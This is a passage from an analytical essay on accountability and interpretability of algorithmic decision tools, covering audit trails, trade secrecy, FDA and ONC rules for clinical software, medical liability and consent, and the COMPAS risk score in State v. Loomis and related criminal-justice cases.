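Accountability means that an identifiable party must justify a decision and bear consequences for it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that this depends on records. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which version was running that day, what instructions and settings it had, and who approved it. Even a perfectly readable model would not supply this information, which is often scattered across emails and engineers' tools.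 Ojewale and colleagues therefore propose a dated log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

Those who profit from a model are often not the ones harmed by its errors. Rudin points out that a typing mistake in a COMPAS questionnaire could keep someone in prison for years without affecting the company that sold the software. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. A shorter model that needs fewer entries would reduce this risk but earn a vendor less.

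Rudin also describes how Google displayed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter during the 2018 California wildfires. The company's secret model rated the air as good when other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, explain such cases with an idea from economics. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent acts on a principal's behalf but has different interests and knows more. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the organisations that build or use decision-making models as its agents. These agents include private lenders and employers, because the law gives them duties towards the public, such as not discriminating.

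An organisation designing a model may spend too little on quality that outsiders cannot measure, or reduce only the errors that attract blame. The public notices when a released defendant reoffends but rarely notices when a court detains someone needlessly. Disclosing information about the model exposes the organisation to lawsuits, bad publicity and competition, while most of the benefit goes to other people. It therefore has a motive to keep the model secret, and even to choose a complex model where a readable one would work nearly as well.

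This argument identifies a motive but is not evidence that any particular owner acted on it. The maker of the health algorithm had similar incentives and still confirmed the bias and worked on a repair. But a regulator cannot count on every company to do so, and an owner's assessment of how much secrecy it needs deserves some scepticism.

### Trade secrets and gaming

The usual argument for trade secrecy is that companies will invest less in good models if competitors can copy them. Rudin accepts that BreezoMeter might not have developed its technology if it had been required to publish it.

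Cofone and Strandburg think the need to recover investment is a weak defence of secrecy when a government builds its own model or pays a company to design one, since the budget or contract already covers the development. The defence is stronger for a product that a company develops at its own expense and sells to many customers. Even then, secrecy may last much longer than the owner needs to recover its investment. A trade secret normally lasts only until a competitor takes the product apart or invents the same thing, but competitors cannot buy a decision-making model and examine it, and often only the owner has the data needed to build another. Buyers also struggle to judge a model's quality even after using it, so secrecy may reward the developers of poor models as well as good ones.

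The other defence is gaming, which means changing one's inputs to get an undeserved result. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosing an input creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

- The input is an imperfect stand-in for what the owner really wants to know.
- People can change it.
- Changing it is worth the cost to them.
- Changing it does not make them more deserving of the result.

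Borrowers who ask for higher credit limits to improve their debt ratios meet all four conditions for gaming a model. A defendant's age fails the second condition, and paying off a debt fails the fourth because it lowers the borrower's actual risk. Most of what COMPAS's critics wanted to know, such as its label, its error rates and how it uses age, would not help anyone game it.

Rudin argues that a model people can game was probably badly designed. This seems right for credit scores but too strong for fraud detection or tax audits, where a clue may be useful only while cheats do not know about it.

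Both defences are mainly objections to publication, and an owner can show an auditor a model without publishing it. Casper and colleagues describe secure rooms, legal duties of confidentiality and software that lets auditors run any test on a model without copying its parameters. A company that refuses an audit even with these safeguards has to explain what harm the audit would do.

### Which questions require an interpretable model

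Most audit questions can be answered with data and records.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Do errors fall more heavily on one group? | Outputs, true outcomes and each person's group |
| Does the model predict what matters? | The label and a separate measure of what matters |
| Does a suspected input affect the output? | The ability to submit cases |
| Did the owner use the right facts about someone? | The inputs on file and that person's own records |
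| Who approved this version, and why? | A dated log |
| Does the model rely on something nobody suspects? | A model that people can read, or full access and time to search |

Only the last question clearly requires interpretability, and it covers some of the most dangerous faults, such as the asthma rule. White-box access to a large neural network helps auditors search for such faults but does not give them a list of rules to read. An interpretable model also makes the third question easy to answer. Anyone can work out on paper what the three-rule CORELS list would predict if a defendant were two years older.

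An auditor can start with limited access. Cofone and Strandburg propose beginning with error rates, which an owner can publish without exposing trade secrets or helping people game the model. If the rates differed greatly between groups, the owner would have to justify the disparity or disclose more. Some disparity is unavoidable when the groups' underlying rates differ, so a disparity should prompt an inquiry but not determine its outcome. The auditor can next request the label and the training data, which explained the bias in the health algorithm. If those do not explain the disparity, the auditor has good reason to request the model itself.

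## What clinicians, patients and device regulators need

Unlike an auditor, who can compare thousands of decisions, a clinician has to decide about one patient, often within minutes. The patient then has to agree to the treatment, and if it causes harm, the hospital has to find out why. Each of them needs something different from a model. Under US law, decision-support software can avoid federal device regulation only if clinicians can check the basis of its advice.

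### What each person has to do

To override a model when it is wrong, a clinician needs a reason they can check in the time they have. Suppose an alarm rates a patient as critically ill mainly because of a very high potassium reading. If the screen shows that reading, a nurse can check it and see that the laboratory marked the blood sample as damaged. Damage to a sample can falsely raise its potassium reading, so the nurse knows to order another test. Heat maps seldom provide a fact like this, which may be why those in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did so little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

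Explanations can also raise questions that nobody at the bedside can answer. Mannocci and colleagues point out that an explanation may contain a threshold for blood pressure or glucose that differs from the one in medical guidelines. A doctor cannot tell whether the model's threshold is better or a mistake. Someone has to settle such questions before the hospital starts using the model.

A patient needs enough information to accept or refuse a treatment, including what it involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. Ethicists disagree about whether the patient also needs an explanation of the model.

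After harm, a hospital needs a cause that it can fix. If a patient dies of sepsis and no team came, several things could have gone wrong:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A blood result reached the model late | Stored inputs and their times | Fix the data feed |
| The alert threshold was too high | Missed cases across many patients | Lower the threshold |
| The model had learned a misleading pattern | The score after changing the suspect input in this case and similar ones | Edit, retrain or withdraw the model |
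| The alarm sounded and nobody responded | A log of alerts and responses | Change staffing or how alerts reach staff |

Only a misleading pattern requires anyone to understand the model. The hospital can find the other causes from good records.

### When software escapes device regulation

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, last revised on 29 January 2026.

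1. The software does not analyse a medical image, or a signal such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

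Software that fails a condition is still legal, but its maker has to follow the rules for devices, which can include getting FDA clearance or approval before selling it. In effect, the regulator oversees the product unless the clinician can check its advice.

Software can meet the FDA's condition about independent review without using an interpretable model. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the maker should state the software's purpose, the intended patients and the inputs it needs. The maker should also describe in plain language how it developed the algorithm, what data it used and how well the algorithm performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should show relevant facts and any missing or unexpected data. The maker can summarize the method at a level that suits the user, and the FDA gives machine learning as one example of a method.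 The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient.

A well-documented black box might therefore qualify, but its documentation gives a doctor limited help with a single recommendation. A doctor who reads that a model was right for 85% of patients in a study still does not know whether it is right about the patient in front of them.

The FDA considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. It also notes that automation bias, its term for over-reliance, gets worse under time pressure. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts heart trouble in the next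 24 hours, the FDA will oversee it as a device.

The 2026 revision loosened one restriction. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, unregulated software previously had to offer a list of treatments, but the FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. The limit on urgent decisions remains. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth and still did not define "time-critical". The guidance is not binding, so a maker can argue that its product meets the conditions in some other way.

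### The end of the federal label for predictive tools

Separate rules cover hospitals' health-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and 99% of hospitals had a certified system in 2024. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a rule that made developers give users "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supplied, so that users could judge whether the tool was fair, valid, effective and safe. The requirement took effect in January 2025.

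These attributes numbered 31, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it learned from, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. This information did not make a model interpretable, but it was the kind of detail about development that helps an auditor. A hospital could have learned from it that the developer of a sepsis model had tested the model against billing codes.

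ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, ends the requirement on 28 December 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule removes both the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC's main reason is that most clinicians did not look at the labels. This claim came from developers, who had an interest in dropping the requirement, but it is plausible for doctors on busy wards.

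The stronger objection is that clinicians were never the main readers of the labels. Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed removing the labels, and that some commenters said they were for the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals now have to obtain the same information through their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) adds that ONC expects developers to invest their savings rather than lower their prices, so hospitals may pay as much as before and do more of the checking. ONC may address AI oversight again in its next rule, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information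 Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

A hospital can learn how often clinicians reverse a model's decisions without understanding the model, as long as it records both decisions. In a federal pilot in six states, for example, Medicare uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. The vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%.

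The EU is moving slowly towards more disclosure. Its AI Act will apply to high-risk AI in medical devices from August 2028. Makers must design a system so that the organisation using it can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and so that the people overseeing it can override it. This wording is looser than the requirement for clear and verifiable explanations that Mannocci and colleagues attribute to the Act. As with the FDA's guidance, a maker could probably meet many of the Act's requirements with good instructions and test results.

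### An image classifier and a deterioration alarm

A network that reads chest X-rays is a device under US law because it analyses an image, and making it interpretable would not change that. The best available check is for the radiologist to look at the same image, and a marked region shows them where to look. But the mark does not rule out that the network is relying on a shortcut, so the hospital still needs to test it on images from other places.

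An alarm for patients who are getting worse usually works from a table of vital signs and blood results. An interpretable model has a good chance of matching a black box on such data, and it can show the few values that raised the score, which matters because a nurse has little time to read more. Under the FDA's guidance, a sepsis alarm would normally be a device, however simple its formula, because it is meant to prompt action within minutes or hours. Without a definition of "time-critical", though, a maker could claim that its score only suggests which patients to look at next.

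The FDA's conditions do not classify products by how easily people can understand them. A five-item score used in an emergency is a device, while a language model that suggests diagnoses to a doctor from written notes might not be, if the decision is not urgent and the doctor can review the basis of the suggestion. The same model would be a device if it analysed scans or advised patients directly.

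### A language model that questions the patient

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case as a doctor does. It starts with the patient's initial complaint, asks questions, orders tests and then gives a diagnosis. The system runs several AI agents on top of an existing language model, and the agents discuss the case in writing. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026.

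IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* describes the two sets of simulated cases that the researchers used. One contained 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the other contained 325 patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The physicians in the comparison were generalists who could consult reference materials.

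| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard published cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| Emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The system also chose tests that would have cost a half to a third as much as the physicians' tests.

Most of the accuracy came from the underlying language model. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 with a short prompt and no team of agents diagnosed 78.9% of the hard cases. The agents added about four percentage points and cut the cost of testing by about $3,000 a case, but they made no significant difference on the emergency cases. Reading the agents' whole discussion would therefore not show a hospital how the system got most of its answers.

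In the simulation, relying on one generalist instead of the opaque MAI-DxO would mean 47 fewer correct diagnoses in every 100 very hard cases. A hospital could not choose an interpretable model instead, because no points score can question a patient about an unexplained illness. London's argument for judging medical AI by its results is therefore much stronger here than when two models differ by one point of AUC.

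The usual reply, that doctors may ignore advice they don't understand, is also weaker for the hard cases. If doctors accepted only half of the system's correct diagnoses of these cases and got all the rest wrong, they would still be right 41.6% of the time, compared with 36.1% without the system. Under the same assumptions, they would be right on only 40.2% of the emergency cases, which is worse than working alone. They would need to accept at least 59% of the system's correct diagnoses of those cases to do better.

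But the comparison overstates what a real patient would lose. Specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, and the study did not include them. Each case also needed a known diagnosis so that the researchers could grade the answers, while many real patients never get one. Because the study was a simulation, it could not measure whether patients recovered. Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston alongside standard care, with patients' consent, and to compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions.

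Evidence from real patients' records is consistent with the simulation. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an earlier study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one emergency case, the model correctly suggested that a patient's history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart, explained the symptoms.

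That case also shows why a diagnosis can need less explanation than a risk score. A doctor who reads "lupus" can check the patient's history, examine the patient and order tests for an inflamed heart. If these confirm the diagnosis, the doctor has little need to know how the model reached it. A doctor cannot confirm a 30% risk of deterioration this way, because the patient will either deteriorate or not, and either outcome is consistent with that risk. Checking a suggested diagnosis can show that it is wrong, but it will not reveal an illness that the model did not suggest and the doctor did not consider.

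The model's written reasoning is useful mainly as a list of things to check, because it may not describe how the model reached its answer. A doctor should ask whether each stated finding is in the patient's record, what evidence counts against the diagnosis, and which test would distinguish it from the next most likely diagnosis.

### Who is liable

In a US malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor would have done, and that this caused an injury. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this test to doctors who use AI software. A doctor's risk of liability depends mainly on whether the care was standard, even if the software's advice was better.

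| Software recommends | Doctor | Risk of liability if the patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows | Low |
| Standard care | Overrides | High |
| Unusual care | Follows | High |
| Unusual care | Overrides | Low |

Doctors are then safest using the software to confirm what they already planned, which wastes most of its value in hard cases. Jurors may judge this differently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose. Accepting advice to give the standard dose reduced the doctor's risk of liability, but rejecting advice to give an unusual dose offered no similar protection.

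Opacity matters most when a doctor follows unusual advice from software. Saying that the software recommended a treatment is a poor legal defence, because it doesn't explain why the treatment suited that patient. The doctor has a good defence if tests confirmed what the software suggested, such as a diagnosis of lupus. A doctor who overrides the software should also record the reason, since a plaintiff's lawyer can cite the software's prediction if it proves correct.

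Courts may come to expect doctors to use such tools once competent doctors routinely do, but a tool's high score in a simulation does not create a legal duty to use it.

The hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence, and in many states for carelessly choosing or maintaining equipment. If it ignored its own records of missed cases, those records could become evidence against it. A patient can also bring a product liability claim against the maker, but usually has to prove a defect, which is hard when outsiders cannot inspect the model. If the model was not regulated as a device because clinicians could review its advice, the maker can also argue that the clinician was responsible for the decision.

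The EU has made it easier for patients to prove that software is defective. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect when the patient shows that it is likely. An opaque model may therefore increase its maker's legal risk instead of reducing it.

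### Whether consent requires an explanation

Blackman and Veerapen (2025) review this dispute in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical artificial intelligence explainability*. They find a strong case against black boxes that make decisions by themselves, but not against all unexplainable medical AI. In their view, many critics treat a doctor's use of an unexplained tool as if the tool were deciding alone.

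They compare unexplained AI with idiopathic diseases, which have no known cause, and with diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling out everything else. Doctors diagnose and treat idiopathic diseases, and patients consent, even though nobody knows why the patient became ill. If consent is valid in these cases, a lack of explanation alone cannot make it invalid.

The comparison with idiopathic disease counters the claim that consent always requires a full explanation, but it is weaker when a company is hiding an explanation that exists. A vendor could tell a hospital which inputs its model uses, whereas nobody can tell a patient the cause of an idiopathic disease. A doctor can also explain what an idiopathic diagnosis is based on, such as negative test results.

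McDougall (2019) raises a different problem in *Computer knows best?* Software that ranks treatments has to rank them by some goal, such as how long patients survive. A patient who would accept a shorter life with fewer side effects might want a different order. Even with a perfect account of the calculation, this patient would still need to know the ranking's goal to consent properly.

US law does not clearly require doctors to tell patients more than a treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives. Some states judge disclosure by what a reasonable doctor would say and others by what a reasonable patient would want to know, but both standards concern those three subjects. If a doctor has confirmed a diagnosis independently, they can explain it without mentioning how the software works. If the recommendation rests on the software's output alone, the doctor should tell the patient so and explain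 what the software predicts, how often it is wrong for similar patients and whether a decision can be made without it. A hospital that cannot supply those facts has no sound basis for asking the patient to rely on the software.

### A specification for each use

With the federal label ending, a hospital should write these requirements into its purchase contract and apply them again after every update.

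| | Image classifier | Deterioration alarm | Diagnostic language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of model | A black box is acceptable after outside testing | An interpretable model, unless a black box is better by a margin the hospital set in advance | A black box, with a doctor making the decision |
| What the clinician sees | The suspicious region, and error rates for similar patients and scanners | The score, the values that raised it, their times and any missing data | Findings for and against, with links to the record, and the main alternatives |
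| What the clinician does | Records their own reading before seeing the output | Examines the patient and checks any surprising value | Confirms the diagnosis before risky treatment, where a test exists |
| What the patient hears | That software helped to read the scan, and who made the decision | A general notice, with details if the score limits their care | That AI suggested the diagnosis, and what confirmed it or that nothing did |
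| What the hospital stores | The image, version, output and both readings | The inputs, score, threshold, version and response | The whole exchange, the version, its instructions and the final decision |
| Reason to withhold it | No test on images from other hospitals | No silent test on local patients, or no team to respond | No trial that includes cases the model gets wrong |

In an emergency there may be no time to confirm a language model's diagnosis. The hospital should then use the model like an alarm, to summon a doctor or prompt a test, until a trial shows that acting immediately on its advice leaves patients better off.

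## What a defendant and a court need

A defendant cannot refuse a prison sentence as a patient can usually refuse a treatment, and the state seeking the sentence is his opponent, whereas a doctor wants the patient to recover. The state has to justify its decision to the person it confines in terms that person can dispute, so contestability matters as well as accuracy. COMPAS was right about roughly two people in three in Broward County, but a defendant cannot use that figure to show that he is one of the people it was wrong about.

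In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence that a judge had based partly on a confidential report the defence never saw, because Gardner had no opportunity to deny or explain the information. A Wisconsin appeals court later extended this reasoning to lesser penalties and observed that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct a report about himself. A software risk score is harder to classify when its method is secret, because the defendant can see the score but not how it was calculated.

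### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors believed Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included Loomis's COMPAS scores. He scored as high risk on all three scales, which cover reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

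The report also included a notice that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to consider them. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled 11 years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) sets out his three arguments, all based on due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure:

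- A defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and Loomis could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret.
- A defendant has a right to an individual sentence, and COMPAS compares people with groups.
- COMPAS takes sex into account, and a court may not sentence someone on that basis.

An expert witness for Loomis added that the judge did not even know which state's population the software had compared him with.

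All seven justices ruled against Loomis. They reasoned that, despite the secrecy, he could verify the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history printed in the report, and could use other information to argue that the scores were wrong. Unlike in Gardner's case, the judge had seen nothing that Loomis had not. The justices also held that a score can contribute to an individual sentence if it is one factor among several. They concluded that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

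The ruling does limit what judges can do with COMPAS. They may use it to find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on whether supervision would be safe. A judge who considers the score must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any background report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge of five things:

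- The owner has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and users must keep checking and updating such tools as populations change.
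- COMPAS was designed for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The developer had made the last point himself, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

### What the ruling left unanswered

Loomis could dispute some things about his score and not others.

| What a defendant may want to dispute | What Loomis could do |
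|---|---|
| A fact about his record | Check the 21 printed answers |
| The effect of that fact on the score | Nothing, because the weights were secret |
| Whether COMPAS works for people in Wisconsin | Cite studies from other states, which disagreed |
| Whether the score should affect the sentence | Argue that other evidence outweighed it |

A full COMPAS assessment has 137 questions, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the answers missing from the printed list affect the risk scores. The secrecy also meant that neither Loomis nor the state could prove how COMPAS uses sex. Loomis believed that it counts being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compares each person with others of the same sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still concluded that using sex makes the scores more accurate. It relied on general research about men's and women's offending, without knowing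 how COMPAS used sex.

From the five warnings, a judge learns to be careful with the score, but not which direction to adjust it or by how much. A judge who sees a score of eight out of ten and reads that COMPAS may overrate minority defendants' risk cannot work out whether this defendant's score should be six. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law-review article, argues that the ruling failed to protect due process.

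The best defence of the ruling is that the score made no difference. The trial judge said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it, and the justices found that the judge had given it "little or no weight". But this defence does not cover the most important cases, those in which a score does change the sentence. Courts would have no reason to buy scores if this never happened, and any defendant it happens to needs a way to answer the score. A judge's own account may not identify these cases, since participants in Green and Chen's experiment did not seem to notice that a risk score had changed how they weighed other factors.

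The US Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, then declined to hear it in June 2017. The Wisconsin ruling therefore stands but does not bind courts in other states.

### A wrong entry and its effect

Loomis's right to check his answers is worth little unless he can also find out what a wrong answer did to his score. With a 1% chance of error in each of 130 entries, about 73% of forms contain at least one error, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 130 times is about 0.27. This assumes that the errors are independent, and the result depends heavily on the error rate and the length of the form:

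| Entries on the form | Forms with an error, if 0.1% of entries are wrong | If 1% are wrong | If 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 21 | 2.1% | 19.0% | 34.6% |
| 130 | 12.2% | 72.9% | 92.8% |

Real errors probably cluster, for instance when an interviewer opens the wrong person's file. Fewer forms would then contain errors, but each of those forms would contain more.

Many errors in a defendant's record don't change the result, and with a readable model anyone can tell which ones do. The five-item RiskSLIM score gives a man of 30 with four prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, one point and an estimated risk of 50%. If a clerk types three arrests instead of four, the score stays the same, but if the clerk types five, the man gets a second point and his estimated risk rises to 73.1%. His lawyer can show the judge both the error and its effect in a minute.

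*When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York. He had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score, and the parole board refused to release him. He found that one of the answers in his assessment was wrong. Because he did not know how much that answer counted, he could not show how correcting it would affect his score, and he could not persuade anyone to correct it.

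Rodríguez had almost everything that the Wisconsin justices considered sufficient. He could read the answers and argue that the rest of his record contradicted the score, but he lacked a second score calculated with the right answer. Northpointe could have supplied one without revealing its formula, by scoring the corrected form and giving him both results. A right to rescoring would be an easy improvement wherever a court still uses a secret tool. It would not let a defendant argue that an answer deserves less weight than the software gives it, because he would need the formula to do so.

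### The case for a complex bail model

Judges who use no software also jail people needlessly, and a more accurate model might keep many of those people out of jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated the possible gain in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained boosted trees on several years of arrests in New York City to predict who would fail to return to court if a judge released them before trial. State law told judges to consider only this risk, which the researchers call "crime" for short.

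In simulations, using the model's predictions to decide whom to release could cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. If judges detain 260 of every 1,000 defendants, the second option would keep up to about 109 of them out of jail. The simulations also found reductions in other kinds of crime, including violent crime, and found that courts could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in detention.

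The data behind estimates like these contain outcomes only for people whom judges released, because nobody knows whether a person in jail would have returned to court. Hospital models mostly don't have this problem. A judge may also have noticed something that the records omit, such as a threat made in the courtroom. Detained people whose records suggest low risk may then be more dangerous than released people with the same records, and a model trained on the released people would underestimate the risk of the detained people.

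Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Cases in New York were assigned to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Suppose two judges each see 100 people. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to return. The model then picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. If seven of those ten were among the people who failed to return, the remaining 80 include only 11 failures, three fewer than among the 80 the strict judge released. Every outcome in this comparison is known, because the lenient judge released all 90.

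The method can only estimate the effects of detaining more people than a lenient judge does. To estimate what would happen if courts released people whom judges had detained, the researchers had to infer their outcomes from those of released people with similar records. They tested how sensitive the results were to this inference, but only a trial in which courts release more people could confirm the larger figures.

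Even if the estimates are right, they show that a complex model could beat judges, not that it would beat a readable model. The three-rule CORELS list matched COMPAS, and a court could compare a points score for bail with a complex model in the same way. If the complex model were clearly better, refusing to use it would keep people in jail who would have come back to court.

A court could reduce this conflict by using an opaque model only in the defendant's favour. A defendant released because of a low score has little reason to contest it, and the Loomis ruling already lets judges use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison. To detain someone, the judge would still need reasons that the defendant could check. The protection is incomplete, because judges who get used to seeing low scores may start to hold the lack of one against a defendant.

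### Software that produces the evidence

Risk scores affect bail, sentencing and parole. Other software helps convict people. Police use facial recognition to find suspects, and laboratories use programs to interpret samples containing DNA from several people. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024) describes how such DNA programs work and reports interviews with 17 people who do or support public defence work.

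A DNA-mixture program compares two explanations of the same sample. If the analyst thinks that three people contributed, it calculates

likelihood ratio = P(data if the defendant and two unknown people contributed) / P(data if three unknown people contributed)

where P stands for probability. A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable if the defendant contributed. It does not mean that the odds are 1,000 to one that he did, because those odds also depend on the rest of the evidence. If the other evidence put the odds at 1 to 10,000, multiplying by 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. A juror who hears only "1,000 times" could easily think that the case is proved.

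The ratio also depends on the analyst, who decides how many people contributed and which two explanations to compare. A defence lawyer needs to know these choices and what the result would be under other reasonable ones. In a real case, nobody knows for certain who contributed, so laboratories test the programs on mixtures made from known people's DNA. A program that does well on good samples from three people may do badly on a degraded sample from five. Jin and Salehi note that laboratories often use these programs on complex samples, for which the programs' reliability is much disputed.

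A defendant identified through facial recognition needs different disclosures. An officer chooses a photograph, sometimes edits it, runs it against a database and picks a possible match from a list of candidates. The defence would want to see the original photograph, any edits and the other candidates, because another strong match could suggest that someone else committed the crime. Many police departments treat a match only as a lead, so a prosecutor may never present it at trial.

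Defendants have gone to court to see the source code of DNA programs, with mixed results. In 2015 a California appeals court let the maker of TrueAllele, a widely used program, keep its code secret. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered confidential access to the same program's code in *State v. Pickett*. Access can expose faults. After a federal judge ordered the release of the code for a program developed by New York City's laboratory, a defence expert found that the program discarded some data in ways its users would not necessarily know about.

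But a program can be hard to follow even with its source code. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines, and its developer estimated in the New Jersey case that reading them all would take eight and a half years. Most defendants would benefit more from having an expert run the program on test samples and on the evidence itself with different settings.

The public defenders whom Jin and Salehi interviewed relied heavily on outside experts and specialist colleagues to tell them what information to request, look for flaws in the results and help explain them to judges and jurors. But suitable experts were hard to find, and the defenders had little money to hire them. Some judges and jurors also accepted software results uncritically. Several interviewees said that when a judge allowed a rigorous examination, the prosecutors or the software company withdrew the evidence. That may help the client, but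 it also keeps any fault in the program hidden from later defendants.

A right to inspect software is also of little use to a public defender who has no time to exercise it. Jin and Salehi cite a national study in which almost 75% of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 400 misdemeanours or 150 felonies per lawyer per year. In New Orleans, some defenders once had so many cases that they could spend only seven minutes on each client.

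In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Rudin and the law professor Brandon Garrett propose a stronger right. A glass box is an interpretable model. They argue that lawyers, judges and jurors should be able to understand any AI that the government uses in a criminal case, and that the government should have to justify every exception. Courts have hesitated to order disclosure partly because they assume that secret or complex systems are more accurate, an assumption Rudin disputes in earlier work. Garrett and Rudin add that criminal justice records contain many errors that people need to be able to spot.

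This puts the burden on the right party, since the government, not the defendant, chooses the software. The proposal fits risk scores well but is harder to apply to facial recognition, which has no equally good readable substitute. In that case the government would have to either justify an exception, presumably with strong test results, or treat the match as a lead and prove its case with other evidence.

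### Proposed Rule 707

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires a party that calls an expert to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and reliably applies reliable methods. An expert who relies on AI must meet this standard, but the rule does not clearly cover a witness who only runs an AI system and repeats its output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) cites law professor Jeffrey Bellin's point that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

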